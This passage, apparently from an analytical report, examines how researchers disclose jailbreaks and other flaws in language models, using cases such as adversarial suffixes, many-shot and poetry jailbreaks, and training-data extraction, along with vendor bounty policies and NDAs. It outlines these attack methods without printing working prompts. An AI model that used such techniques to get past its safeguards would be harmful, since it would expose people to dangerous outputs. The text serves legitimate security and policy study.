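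Prompt injection is different again, because a company that runs an open-weight model to sort its email is the victim of an injection and has good reason to install a better version or add a filter. The developer can't do this for the company, so the company has to hear about the flaw. Publishing the flaw therefore has some of the value it has in ordinary software, and the same drawback that attackers will learn about it too.

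### The invented example with incomplete fixes

The earlier invented example assumed that attacks stopped when the fix arrived, apart from 12 against users who installed it late. A hosted model has no late installers, but some attacks may still get through after the fix. With an open-weight model, attackers can continue to use old copies. To include these attacks, the calculation has to cover a fixed period, here 24 months from the discovery:

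harm = (attacks per month before the fix × months until the fix) + (share of attacks that still work × attacks per month after the fix × months remaining)

As before, there are 2 attacks a month while the method is secret and 30 once it is public. The fix takes 12 months under secrecy, 1 month with immediate publication and 3 months under an embargo. For the hosted model, the two reductions come from *Rapid Response*, so either 1 in 240 or 1 in 15 attacks still works after the fix. The open-weight figures are based on the assumption that 4 in 5 attackers keep using an old copy. The last row adds a plan in which the finder publishes only the general kind of flaw, and attackers learn nothing useful from it.

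| | Hosted, 1 in 240 attacks still works | Hosted, 1 in 15 still works | Open-weight, 4 in 5 still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 24.1 | 25.6 | 43.2 |
| Immediate publication | 32.9 | 76 | 582 |
| Embargo, then the full method | 8.6 | 48 | 510 |
| Embargo, then only the general kind | 6.2 | 8.8 | 39.6 |

When the fix is nearly complete, the ranking is the same as in software, and an embargo followed by full publication does much better than secrecy. If more than about 3 per cent of attacks still work, secrecy does better, because publication attracts so many new attackers that even a low success rate does a lot of harm. An embargo that ends with a general description is best in all three columns. But the developer may not hurry if it knows that the finder will never publish the method, and if the fix still takes 12 months, this plan has the same result as secrecy. A general description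 could also help skilled attackers. If it raised the rate to 10 attacks a month after the fix, the total in the middle column would be 20, which is still below the total for secrecy.

The totals for publication also assume that attackers stay interested for two years. If they gave up six months after the embargo ended, publishing the full method would lead to 18 attacks in the middle column, again fewer than under secrecy. Good data on how long people keep using public jailbreaks would therefore help a finder more than another measurement of how often the jailbreaks work.

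If attackers already use the jailbreak 15 times a month, secrecy becomes by far the worst choice for a hosted model. It leads to 192 attacks in the middle column, compared with 76 under immediate publication, 87 under an embargo that ends with publication of the full method, and 66 under an embargo that ends with a general description.

For the open-weight model, the speed of the fix hardly matters. Under secrecy, the new version prevents fewer than five attacks in its first year, because most attackers ignore it. Nearly all the harm depends on whether the method becomes public, and if it does, the total keeps growing as long as people find the old model useful. However, the jump from 2 to 30 attacks a month is plausible only if attackers need the jailbreak. If they can remove the safeguards in other ways and publication raises the rate only to 3, the total is about 58 attacks with immediate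 publication, about 56 with an embargo and full publication, and 43 with secrecy.

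## What researchers have published and what they have held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2. It published a technical paper and a small version with about a twelfth of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the full model, its training data and the code used to train it. GPT-2 could continue almost any passage in convincing English, as OpenAI had intended, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. Borrowing the language of software security, OpenAI called its decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", although GPT-2 had no flaw that needed repair.

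OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then the delay did little to prevent misuse, because two recent Brown University graduates had trained and published a model the same size as the full version in August.

An embargo gives a developer time to repair a flaw, after which secrecy matters less. Nobody could repair GPT-2's ability to write, so the nine months of its staged release were useful only for studying misuse and building tools to detect machine-written text. The lack of observed misuse could mean that the caution worked or that it was unnecessary.

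Once GPT-2 was public, it became a convenient subject for research on flaws. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that the model had memorised parts of its training text and would repeat them, including one person's full name, address and phone number. They chose GPT-2 because it was already available and its training data came from the public internet. They told OpenAI and then published, judging that the benefits outweighed the harm. They admitted that the paper had to reveal some sensitive information to demonstrate the flaw, and the people exposed had no part in the decision to publish.

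### Companies told first, then everyone

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues released almost everything. They wrote a program that searched for text that would make a model answer requests it normally refused. They ran it on small open-weight models, and the text it found also worked on commercial ones. It succeeded up to 84 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66 per cent on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1 per cent on Anthropic's Claude.

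Zico Kolter and his fellow researchers shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. They then released the paper, complete transcripts of harmful answers and the program that generates the strings of text used in the attack. They argued that the technique was straightforward, that similar ones had already appeared in print, and that any determined team would have found it. The companies blocked the strings in the paper, but the program could produce more, and Kolter sent a WIRED reporter new ones that still worked.

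The argument about determined teams is a better reason to publish the idea than to publish the program, because the program also helps people who could never have written it. But the program gave academics outside the large companies an attack to test defences against, and it became one of the standard attacks used for this.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, closely followed the disclosure schedule used for software vulnerabilities. They found on 11 July 2023 that a certain kind of prompt made ChatGPT abandon its usual style and repeat memorised training text. They told OpenAI on 30 August, waited 90 days and then published. They recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200 and estimated that spending more would yield over ten times as many. They also told the developers of the other models they studied,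 although this attack worked only on ChatGPT.

In early August, several other people noticed the same strange behaviour, and at least one described it publicly. None of them realised that the text it produced came from the training data, and Nasr and colleagues had not realised this at first either. The behaviour was therefore already public, but the embargo concealed what it meant. This still had some value, because an attacker would need to know that the text was worth extracting.

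A developer can block a prompt like this fairly easily, but the model still contains the memorised text. Nasr and colleagues concluded that the training that makes a chatbot polite does not remove memorised text. They gave this as a reason to publish, because businesses needed to know not to use such models for private data without extreme safeguards, even if OpenAI had blocked the specific prompt.

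### A withheld number

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reported a flaw much closer to the classical definition of a vulnerability, since it leaked confidential data. The researchers sent many queries to a hosted model and worked out its final layer of weights from the numerical details it returned. For two older OpenAI models, this cost less than $20. The attack also revealed the model's width, which companies keep secret and which gives a rough idea of its total size.

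The researchers notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, as well as several that might be open to a variant of the attack. They got OpenAI's permission before extracting anything from its models, confirmed the results with the company and deleted the data afterwards. In their impact statement, a passage on the paper's likely effects on society, they explain that they waited to publish until the affected products had protections in place. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive.

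The published paper explains the method in full but leaves out one result, the width of the GPT-3.5 models then in service, at OpenAI's request. Carlini and colleagues published the widths of three models that OpenAI had retired, because nobody could do much harm with those. They estimated the cost of extracting the final layer of the GPT-3.5 models but did not extract it.

Readers lost very little from this redaction. They could follow the method and test it on open models, and OpenAI confirmed that the missing number was correct. But the arrangement required a cooperative developer. Carlini and colleagues tested OpenAI's models because they could not get advance permission for any other production models. If a paper includes only products whose developers gave permission, a company can keep its results out by refusing.

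The researchers gave two main reasons for publishing. The vulnerability existed whether or not they reported it, and another group had found it independently at about the same time, so criminals probably could too. They also believed that open discussion would keep later systems from repeating the mistake. Both arguments are strong here because the companies could change the interface at once for everyone. But the repair also affected customers, because the simplest remedy was to remove a setting that some of them used for legitimate purposes, such as keeping a model's output in a required format.

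### A developer that warned its rivals

In 2024 Anthropic found a jailbreak that exploited the growing amount of text a model can read at once. It worked on Anthropic's own models and on competitors' products, including ChatGPT and Gemini. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* states that the company confidentially shared the details with academics and competing AI companies before it published. The company had also added some protections to its own systems.

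Anthropic had found the problem hard to solve and wanted it fixed quickly, so it published the attack in the hope that more researchers would work on it. According to Live Science's *'Jailbreaking' AI services like ChatGPT and Claude 3 Opus is much easier*, the longest version of the attack succeeded about 75 per cent of the time for requests involving deception and 40 per cent for violent or hateful ones. In Anthropic's tests on its own attack, checking and altering prompts before they reached the model cut the success rate from 61 to 2 per cent, but those tests show little about how well the defence would work against attackers who adapt.

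### Deadlines for companies that do not answer

Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, used publication to put pressure on vendors. In August 2025 he ran a "Month of AI Bugs" on his blog, with roughly one new post a day about flaws he had reported privately in the preceding months. Most involved prompt injection in coding assistants and other AI agents. He described one flaw, in GitHub Copilot, when Microsoft released a patch for it, and that flaw received a CVE identifier. The makers of Devin, a coding agent, acknowledged a report he sent in April but had not told him of a fix about 120 days later, so he published that one too.

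Rehberger's posts demonstrated the attacks in enough detail that some readers could have copied them. He wanted users to know that some vendors had left the flaws open. Users can take precautions against prompt injection, so the case for a firm disclosure deadline is stronger for these flaws than for a jailbreak that helps criminals.

Telling the company first does not always lead to a fix. In spring 2026 the security firm LayerX found that a few plain sentences could get Claude to attack a computer network. The Indian Express reported that LayerX had told Anthropic weeks earlier and that the loophole was still open. Closing it might also have stopped companies from using Claude to test their own defences. A developer may accept a reported flaw to keep a useful feature, so a finder who waits for a fix might never get one.

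### Findings published without the prompts

Since 2025, more researchers have published jailbreak results while withholding the prompts that produced them. In November 2025, a group in Italy reported that requests written as poems got past many models' safeguards. Across 25 models, 20 handwritten poems succeeded about 62 per cent of the time on average. The researchers withheld the poems and printed a harmless imitation about baking a cake. They said they had contacted the companies beforehand and offered them the data, and that only Anthropic had replied.

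By the time The Indian Express described the work in 2026, the count had reached 31 systems. The newspaper also printed a line of verse that it presented as the opening of such a prompt. More importantly, anyone who has read the paper's title knows the idea. The researchers had also reported that ordinary harmful requests often worked after a machine converted them into verse. Withholding the poems kept 20 polished examples from attackers but left the method public, so the secrecy gave far less protection than it seemed to. It may still have been a reasonable compromise, since publicity about the method could lead developers to test for it.

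Rich Barton-Cooper's experience shows how many decisions even one redacted report can involve. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal* (2026) describes how he found a jailbreak by accident. In August 2025 he was at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, studying how to detect when an AI agent is secretly working against its user. He needed realistic records of agents misbehaving, so he wrote code that prompted leading models to produce them, and he planned to release it. On 9 September he wondered whether a criminal could reuse the prompt, and after two or three hours of changes he had a universal jailbreak for one model. About three days later he had confirmed that it worked on three of the four leading models he tried.

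He began reporting the jailbreak that month through any official or informal channel he could find. In October he sent the company now called SpaceXAI screenshots of extremely dangerous answers from its model, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that he received only an automated reply. About a year after the discovery, he published an account with test results for 23 models from seven developers. Nine of the models gave fully harmful answers to 84 to 100 per cent of 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks.

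Some of the models had improved. Three recent Claude models gave no fully harmful answers, while an older one had answered every request. Grok 4, one of the easiest to break in late 2025, now answered about 11 per cent of requests, although SpaceXAI has not confirmed that it acted on his report. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released months after he began reporting the jailbreak, still answered 25 to 34 per cent, depending on how much it reasoned first.

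Barton-Cooper withheld the prompt, exactly how it combined its techniques, and the quantities and procedures in the models' sample answers. He offered the full version to AI safety institutes and affected companies on request. He published the rest because every technique had appeared in earlier research and because the results would inform defenders and the public. He remained unsure how much detail was safe, noting that attackers could use even a list of the most vulnerable models to decide where to start.

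Gray Swan, a company that organises contests in attacking AI systems, shared different data with different recipients. In one contest, described in a 2026 report, 464 people made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The organisers sent each developer the attacks on its own models and gave the full collection to the British and American government institutes that test AI. For the public, they planned to release the testing environment and 95 attacks that had worked on one open-weight model but on none of the closed ones.

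### Announcing only that a jailbreak exists

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) usually releases the least. It tests models before and after release, with the developers' cooperation. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* explains that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The safety report published with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July 2026 disclosed that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests, often within hours, but did not reveal the method.

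The effort needed to find a jailbreak can be more useful to know than a success rate. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for FAR.AI, AISI's Xander Davies reported that finding a jailbreak for the same model took about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests that the developer had worked hard to guard against, and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Figures like these let a government compare models without disclosing the prompts. However, they come from experts with unusual access, so they do not show how long an ordinary criminal would need.

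AISI's claim is credible because AISI is a government body and the developer confirmed the finding. An individual who announces a jailbreak without revealing the method lacks both kinds of support. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker with a large following on X, normally makes his successes public. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) reports that he announced a jailbreak of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models just after their release and listed the kinds of dangerous output he had obtained. A private warning would have achieved little in that case, because OpenAI could not recall the copies people had downloaded.

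In July 2026, however, Pliny announced that he was withholding a jailbreak. His record makes the claim plausible, but outsiders cannot check it. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic disputed his claim to have broken Claude Fable 5, even though he had posted examples.

The Indian Express notes that some people keep the jailbreaks they find secret so they can use them before companies fix them. Any survey of published decisions leaves these people out, and probably also misses researchers who reported a flaw privately and never mentioned it again.

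### The cases compared

| Case | Told first, and the wait | Published | Withheld | Reason given for the decision | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | A few research partners; nine months to full release | Larger models in stages | Full model until November | Fear of misuse | No flaw to fix |
| Zou and colleagues (2023) | Four companies; wait not stated | Method, code, transcripts | Very little | Others would find it | Companies blocked known strings |
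| Nasr and colleagues (2023) | OpenAI; 90 days | Method and results | No part of the method | Warning to users of private data | Memorised text remained in the model |
| Carlini and colleagues (2024) | All services known to be vulnerable; until protections were in place | Method, older models' widths | Width of models in service | Others had found it; safer future systems | OpenAI and Google changed interfaces |
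| Anthropic (2024) | Academics and rivals; wait not stated | Method and results | No part of the method | Faster progress on a fix | Partial protections |
| Rehberger (2025) | Each vendor; often months | Detailed demonstrations | Little after the deadline | Warning to users, pressure on vendors | Some vendors issued fixes |
| Poetry paper (2025) | Model companies; wait not stated | Idea and success rates | The poems | Risk of misuse | No confirmed general fix |
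| Pliny on GPT-OSS (2025) | No known private report | Announcement and kinds of output | Unclear | None stated | Downloaded copies stayed the same |
| Gray Swan contest (2026) | Developers and government institutes | Results; 95 attacks planned for release | Attacks that worked on closed models | Support for research on defences | No overall account of fixes |
| Barton-Cooper (2026) | Developers he could reach; about a year | Results, general techniques | Prompt and exact combination | Public warning without a working tool | Uneven improvement |
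| AISI on GPT-5.6 (2026) | OpenAI; until launch | Existence, subject, effort | Method | Help for governments and developers | No public account of each fix |

Many people still publish working attacks, so the cases do not show a steady increase in secrecy. They do suggest that researchers are more careful when a jailbreak produces dangerous instructions than when it leaks data. In 2023, Zou and colleagues could print entire transcripts with fairly little concern about the answers. However, an expert biologist who reviewed some of the answers from Barton-Cooper's tests judged that the models had given extensive, usable detail on high-risk biological subjects, despite mistakes and gaps.

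### What conferences ask of authors

Academic conferences now require authors to explain some of these choices. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has authors complete a checklist. The 2025 version has questions about harmful uses of the work, safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, and whether readers can get the code and reproduce the results. It has no separate question about whether the authors warned the affected company. Authors may answer "no" to a question and give a reason, but the organisers reject papers that leave out the checklist.

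The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy advises giving vendors 45 to 90 days' notice before publication and treats longer delays as exceptional. Authors who explain their disclosure plan may submit a paper for review before notifying the vendor. USENIX Security requires papers to include separate discussions of ethics and open science. It expects authors to share their artifacts by default and justify anything they withhold.

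These rules make authors write down their reasons, which helps reviewers spot a careless release. But they leave the decision largely to the authors, and a reviewer cannot easily judge whether a particular prompt is dangerous. They also come too late for many papers, because researchers often post a paper online before or during review. Zou and colleagues' paper and the poetry paper both first appeared that way. Rehberger and Barton-Cooper published on websites, where no conference rule applied.

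### What partial release protects

Redacting a report helps most when the missing part is hard to rebuild, so withholding a prompt is more useful for the biological requests in Davies's comparison than for the categories an expert can break in ten minutes. Barton-Cooper needed only a few hours to turn his research prompt into a jailbreak, and Pliny independently published a jailbreak based on a similar idea. A skilled attacker might therefore rebuild the withheld prompt fairly quickly, while an unskilled one would probably give up or look elsewhere.

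Withholding details mainly hurts defenders and researchers who aren't chosen to receive them privately. Barton-Cooper removed parts of his prompt one at a time to see which mattered. Removing one part lowered the success rate by 98 percentage points on an older Claude model and by 49 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while removing another made no difference. But he identifies them in the public version only as "component-1" and "component-6", so a company building a filter can learn that one technique accounts for most of the prompt's success, but not which technique it is.

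Other researchers also cannot check the result properly. An AI model graded Barton-Cooper's answers, and he found that it had misjudged about 1 per cent of the apparent successes. That error is small, but nobody outside the labs and institutes can test whether a different grader would agree or whether the prompt still works after an update. His offer of the full version does not cover university groups designing defences or small firms running open-weight models.

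Removing some parts of a report weakens it much less than removing others. A reader rarely needs the dangerous details in a model's answer to understand how its safeguards failed, and a qualified expert can check privately whether the answer is accurate. The working prompt is harder to leave out because it is the evidence for the main claim. Researchers can reduce the loss by letting an independent group rerun the experiment, or by releasing prompts once they no longer work on any model in service. Carlini and colleagues similarly released the widths of retired models. Waiting works less well for open-weight models, which may never go out of service.

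Partial release also requires someone to decide who may see the rest. Barton-Cooper had to decide this himself, and he complained that an independent researcher should not have to referee between companies. If he shares the prompt with too few developers, some of those affected cannot fix their models, but every additional recipient could leak it.

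## The companies' reporting channels and confidentiality terms

A researcher who wants to report a jailbreak privately has to find a channel that accepts jailbreak reports and agree to its terms. Many AI companies offer no channel. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks on biological subjects, but only if the researcher first signs an NDA.

### What 264 vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, looked for the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They took the names from nine product lists kept by the market research firm Gartner, which left out companies that merely advertise themselves as AI businesses. For each company, they searched the standard files where websites list security contacts, the main bug bounty platforms and the web, then checked the company's own site. They found 168 policies and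 sorted every passage about AI by topic. Two researchers independently classified the same 100 passages and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The other 96 companies, or 36 per cent, had no reporting channel. The researchers may have missed a few channels, but an outsider with a flaw to report would probably miss them too. About 40 per cent of the companies ran a bug bounty, and 16 per cent accepted reports without paying for them. The remaining 21 companies offered only a contact point, such as an email address.

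Only 48 companies (18 per cent) mentioned flaws specific to AI. Companies that make models did better than the rest, as about half of them mentioned AI and only 8 per cent had no channel. Among data science platforms, 68 per cent had no channel, though their products are often harder for attackers to reach than a public chatbot.

A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had such a policy but fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code. Researchers could not have known from the policy that it would. Seven companies refused all reports of AI vulnerabilities, including the Brazilian bank Nubank, which described its exclusion as temporary.

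The table shows how often the policies placed some common types of flaw in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
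| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Companies usually accepted reports of flaws that threatened data, accounts or their own intellectual property, and often excluded flaws that affected only what a model wrote. The counts are small, so if one company changed its rule on jailbreaks, the share of companies accepting jailbreak reports would change by about nine percentage points.

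The companies gave different reasons for these exclusions. Amazon saw no clear security impact in some kinds of harmful output. Meta objected to problems that nobody could reproduce consistently, a real difficulty with jailbreaks. OpenAI argued that model problems do not suit a bug bounty because they are not separate vulnerabilities that it can fix directly. That is a good reason to handle jailbreaks differently from ordinary bugs, but a weak reason to discourage reports of them, because developers need working examples to train their defences.

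Piao and colleagues classed nine companies, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, as "active supporters" of AI reports. The label mostly reflects how clearly a company explains its rules, so an active supporter may still exclude jailbreaks. Eight other companies excluded AI problems from their bounties but accepted unpaid reports through a separate route, such as a safety email address.

The exclusions fit poorly with the harms that reach the news. Piao and colleagues matched about 320 incidents from a public database to the companies that mentioned AI. Discrimination and toxic content was the largest category, at 26 per cent of incidents, but only a minority of companies listed harmful content as something to report. The database relies heavily on press coverage, so it probably misses many security flaws that companies fixed quietly.

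Of 33 bounty programmes that covered AI and published their rewards, 20 used the same pay scale for AI and conventional flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional ones of similar severity, and four paid less. Sixty-seven per cent of policies that mentioned AI included a safe harbour, a promise not to pursue researchers who test in good faith, compared with 18 per cent of the others.

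These figures describe the policies as of August 2025. At least twenty companies changed their rules on AI in 2024 and more than fifteen did in the first eight months of 2025, so some details will have changed since.

### Twelve reporting systems compared

A researcher who knows a channel exists may still not know what happens to a report sent there. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems before designing their own form, FLARE-AI. Four of the systems belonged to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other eight to security coordinators, incident databases and similar bodies. Most of the comparison dates from the second half of 2025.

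Of the 12 systems, only those run by Anthropic, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database allowed anonymous reports. Nine had some way for a reported flaw to become public, and eight had a process for sharing reports with other organisations. OpenAI's security form allowed for both sharing and publication, but its form for harmful content, which a person reporting a jailbreak could easily end up using, allowed for neither.

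A company may have a process for sharing reports without using it, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish reports or pass them to competitors.

Many of the AI researchers interviewed did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed, or which one applied to a given flaw. Developers often had two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. The forms ranged from seven fields on OpenAI's security form to 53 on one run by MITRE. Developers said they needed to know the model, its version and how the reporter had accessed it, but most forms asked only for the model's name. Only the forms from CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had published the flaw or planned to, although recipients considered this critical for deciding what to handle first.

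If a model produces sexual images of children, someone who keeps the images or sends them as evidence may be committing a crime. Of the 12 reporting systems, only the AI Incident Database included guidance on this in its form, though Google directed people to a separate route for illegal content.

### The biological-risk bounties

Anthropic and OpenAI both run ongoing bounties for universal jailbreaks that get their models to help with biological threats. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated 16 March, offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. People can apply at any time. Accepted applicants receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a version of Anthropic's latest model with the live safeguards. They may use this access only for authorised testing. The reward depends on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, which Anthropic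 judges at its sole discretion against an internal scale.

Every participant must sign an NDA. They may tell people that the programme exists and that they take part in it. They need Anthropic's permission to disclose any jailbreak ("even resolved ones"), the questions, the models they tested, details of the safeguards or other participants' names. Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever they submit, indefinitely and without further obligation to them.

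OpenAI's programme began as a series of separate rounds. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that made its model answer all ten biological and chemical questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same amount for five biological questions. Both rounds had the same confidentiality rule: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA."

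On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended later that month, leaving GPT-5.6 in scope, and OpenAI intended to cover its later leading models too. Participants still have to apply and sign an NDA, whose terms the announcement does not describe. OpenAI also runs separate safety and security bounties.

Parsons (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, describes four types of bounty: those anyone can see and join, those open to everyone registered on a bounty platform, those that require an application, and those open by invitation only. The two biological bounties require an application. Parsons quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which thinks open programmes bring more varied submissions while invitation-only ones make risks easier to manage. The centre suggests it might work best to combine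 the two, letting anyone take part but giving trusted testers extra access.

Parsons is an executive at Intigriti, which sells bounty services, so he has a commercial interest in companies running more bounty programmes. But he rightly points out that few people have the skills to test AI safeguards, which favours a small private programme, yet many researchers learn those skills in public ones. If companies only admit people with a track record, newcomers have few legitimate places to build one.

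### Anthropic's channels without an NDA

In 2026 Anthropic also opened a programme on the bounty platform HackerOne for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks, after the US government's concerns about the model had interrupted its release. Anthropic invites security researchers to submit potential jailbreaks for review, and according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone may do so without signing an NDA. Researchers may publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

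The programme's terms are close to Anthropic's rules for conventional security flaws, and both are much more open than Anthropic's biological bounty. In its public security bounty, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks them only to coordinate the date. In its responsible disclosure policy, it encourages a researcher whose finding affects several AI services to send each one a separate report.

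Under its older security rules, Anthropic (2026) asked researchers to keep a flaw secret until the company notified them in writing. These rules applied until 7 May 2026, when Anthropic moved its security reports to the new bounty. In the same paragraph of the rules, the company supported researchers' right to publish and promised never to restrict reports to other services. But it set no deadline for giving notice, so a researcher who followed the rule strictly could have waited indefinitely.

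That policy also excluded tests of Anthropic's models and problems with their answers. Anthropic welcomed reports of jailbreaks, but asked people to email them to a different address. The policy's safe harbour protected research that followed the policy, so it was unclear whether it covered someone who had tested a model. More generally, Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing a model for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use, and that a safe harbour written for conventional security may not apply when the same policy excludes jailbreaks.

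| Anthropic or OpenAI programme | Who can report | Reward for a jailbreak | Publication | Reports to other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological risks | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Only with consent, even after a fix | Only with consent |
| OpenAI, biological risks | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | All findings under NDA in the 2025 and April 2026 rounds | No exception in those rounds' published rule |
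| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber jailbreaks | Anyone | None | After agreement on timing | Allowed |

Together, Anthropic's programmes resemble the mixture the National Cyber Security Centre suggested, but Anthropic divides them by subject. Even trusted testers must accept the stricter terms to report a biological jailbreak, whereas strangers can report a cyber jailbreak without accepting them.

### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

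Google defines four types of prompt attack in its AI bounty rules and accepts reports of three. It sends reports of prohibited content elsewhere. Piao and colleagues quote two of Google's reasons for rejecting jailbreaks: a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session", and fully preventing it "may be completely infeasible". The first reason makes sense if the user only gets a rude poem, but if the model helps the user plan an attack, other people are at risk. The second is probably right about jailbreaks in general, but a developer can still block a particular one.

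Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback tools Google offers instead. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it as unsafe, but receives no acknowledgement and can't see whether Google acts on the report. On a separate form for illegal content, Google warns that submitting it does not guarantee any action. Neither tool has a place to describe how a jailbreak works, so a developer who read the complaint would see one bad answer without learning that the same method could produce many others.

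Meta also excludes jailbreaks and problems with model content, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, excludes "model issues" from its bounty but gives a safety email address for reporting them.

Barton-Cooper sent his October 2025 report to that address and received only an automated reply, although his screenshots included redacted evidence of clear instructions for a chemical weapon. One case doesn't show how the company treats others. Grok 4 later became much more resistant to the jailbreak, so someone may have acted on the report without answering. But a researcher who hears nothing can't tell whether to wait, write again or warn somebody else.

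Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that they had to contact people on the right teams directly to get attention for their findings, which most researchers can't do. Gleave reports that even with FAR.AI's standing, the companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee they will act.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak that helps with biological or chemical weapons. This is somewhat overstated, at least for the period when Anthropic invited such reports by email. SpaceXAI also had an address. The stronger complaint is that these addresses came with few commitments. SpaceXAI's sent only an automated reply. By contrast, Anthropic's conventional security policy promised to acknowledge reports within three business days and provide an update on repairs.

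### The case for and against the NDAs

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that NDAs address a serious risk, since criminals could use a jailbreak that a tester published before the developer had blocked it. The answers that testers collect may be even more sensitive, because correct instructions for a weapon remain dangerous after the developer blocks the prompt that produced them. The test questions are also worth keeping secret because they show which biological knowledge the company considers most dangerous.

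These reasons justify different lengths of secrecy. Secrecy that gives a company time to fix a flaw can end once the fix works, but dangerous instructions may have to stay secret permanently. Anthropic's rule restricts both permanently. It even covers the fact that somebody found a jailbreak and Anthropic fixed it, which would help an attacker very little. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that terms this broad protect a company's reputation more than they protect the public.

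It is harder to decide whether to disclose the method itself, because attack techniques often keep working after the prompts that use them stop working. That is a fair reason to withhold some methods after a fix, but also a reason to tell the other developers, which the NDAs make difficult.

Suppose the researcher from the earlier example reports her jailbreak to Alder through a bounty with Anthropic's terms, then finds that it also works on Birch's assistant. Anthropic's published wording seems fairly clear on whether she can tell Birch, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the position on sharing with other companies legally ambiguous. It forbids disclosing a jailbreak outside the programme without consent. The published summary makes no exception for affected rivals, for governments, or for jailbreaks that a participant found before joining. The researcher would have to ask Alder for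 permission to warn Birch, and Alder could refuse or fail to answer.

An NDA also prevents outsiders from checking how well a bounty works. If 20 testers find universal jailbreaks and the company takes a year to block them, the public may not learn either fact unless the company publishes it. A tester who thinks the company has misjudged a submission can't show it to an independent expert. A summary that left out the prompts and dangerous answers would be enough for most outside scrutiny.

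Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, as seeing no reason to accept such terms "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". She adds that the work may go unpaid. This can happen in the biological bounties, since the companies decide which submissions qualify. A tester whose submission doesn't qualify may still be unable to publish it.

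Some qualified people may stay away for this reason. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 bounty, most reactions on the discussion site Hacker News were critical, and one user with a close interest in the subject thought an NDA was "a lot to ask". These comments are weak evidence of how many testers a company loses, and OpenAI later doubled its reward without dropping the NDA. But neither biological bounty offers the option of a 90-day embargo, which some testers might have accepted.

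Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement. It would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. It would also let them inform governments and other affected developers. Barton-Cooper chose a similar form of partial publication for his own jailbreak. He and Gleave would benefit from such terms, but the proposal would address most of the reasons for secrecy with much less harm to everyone else. Its main weakness is that a general description can still help a skilled attacker, so the developer and the researcher would have to agree on how general it should be.

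Rai reports in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* that OpenAI introduced a system in September 2026 for publishing cases in which its models act outside their intended limits. Any employee can flag a case, and OpenAI plans to publish some cases before it has finished investigating or found a remedy, if that would help other researchers. As Rai describes it, OpenAI decides which cases to publish, and the system does not change what outside jailbreakers may publish.

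### Hacktron and OpenAI's conventional bounty

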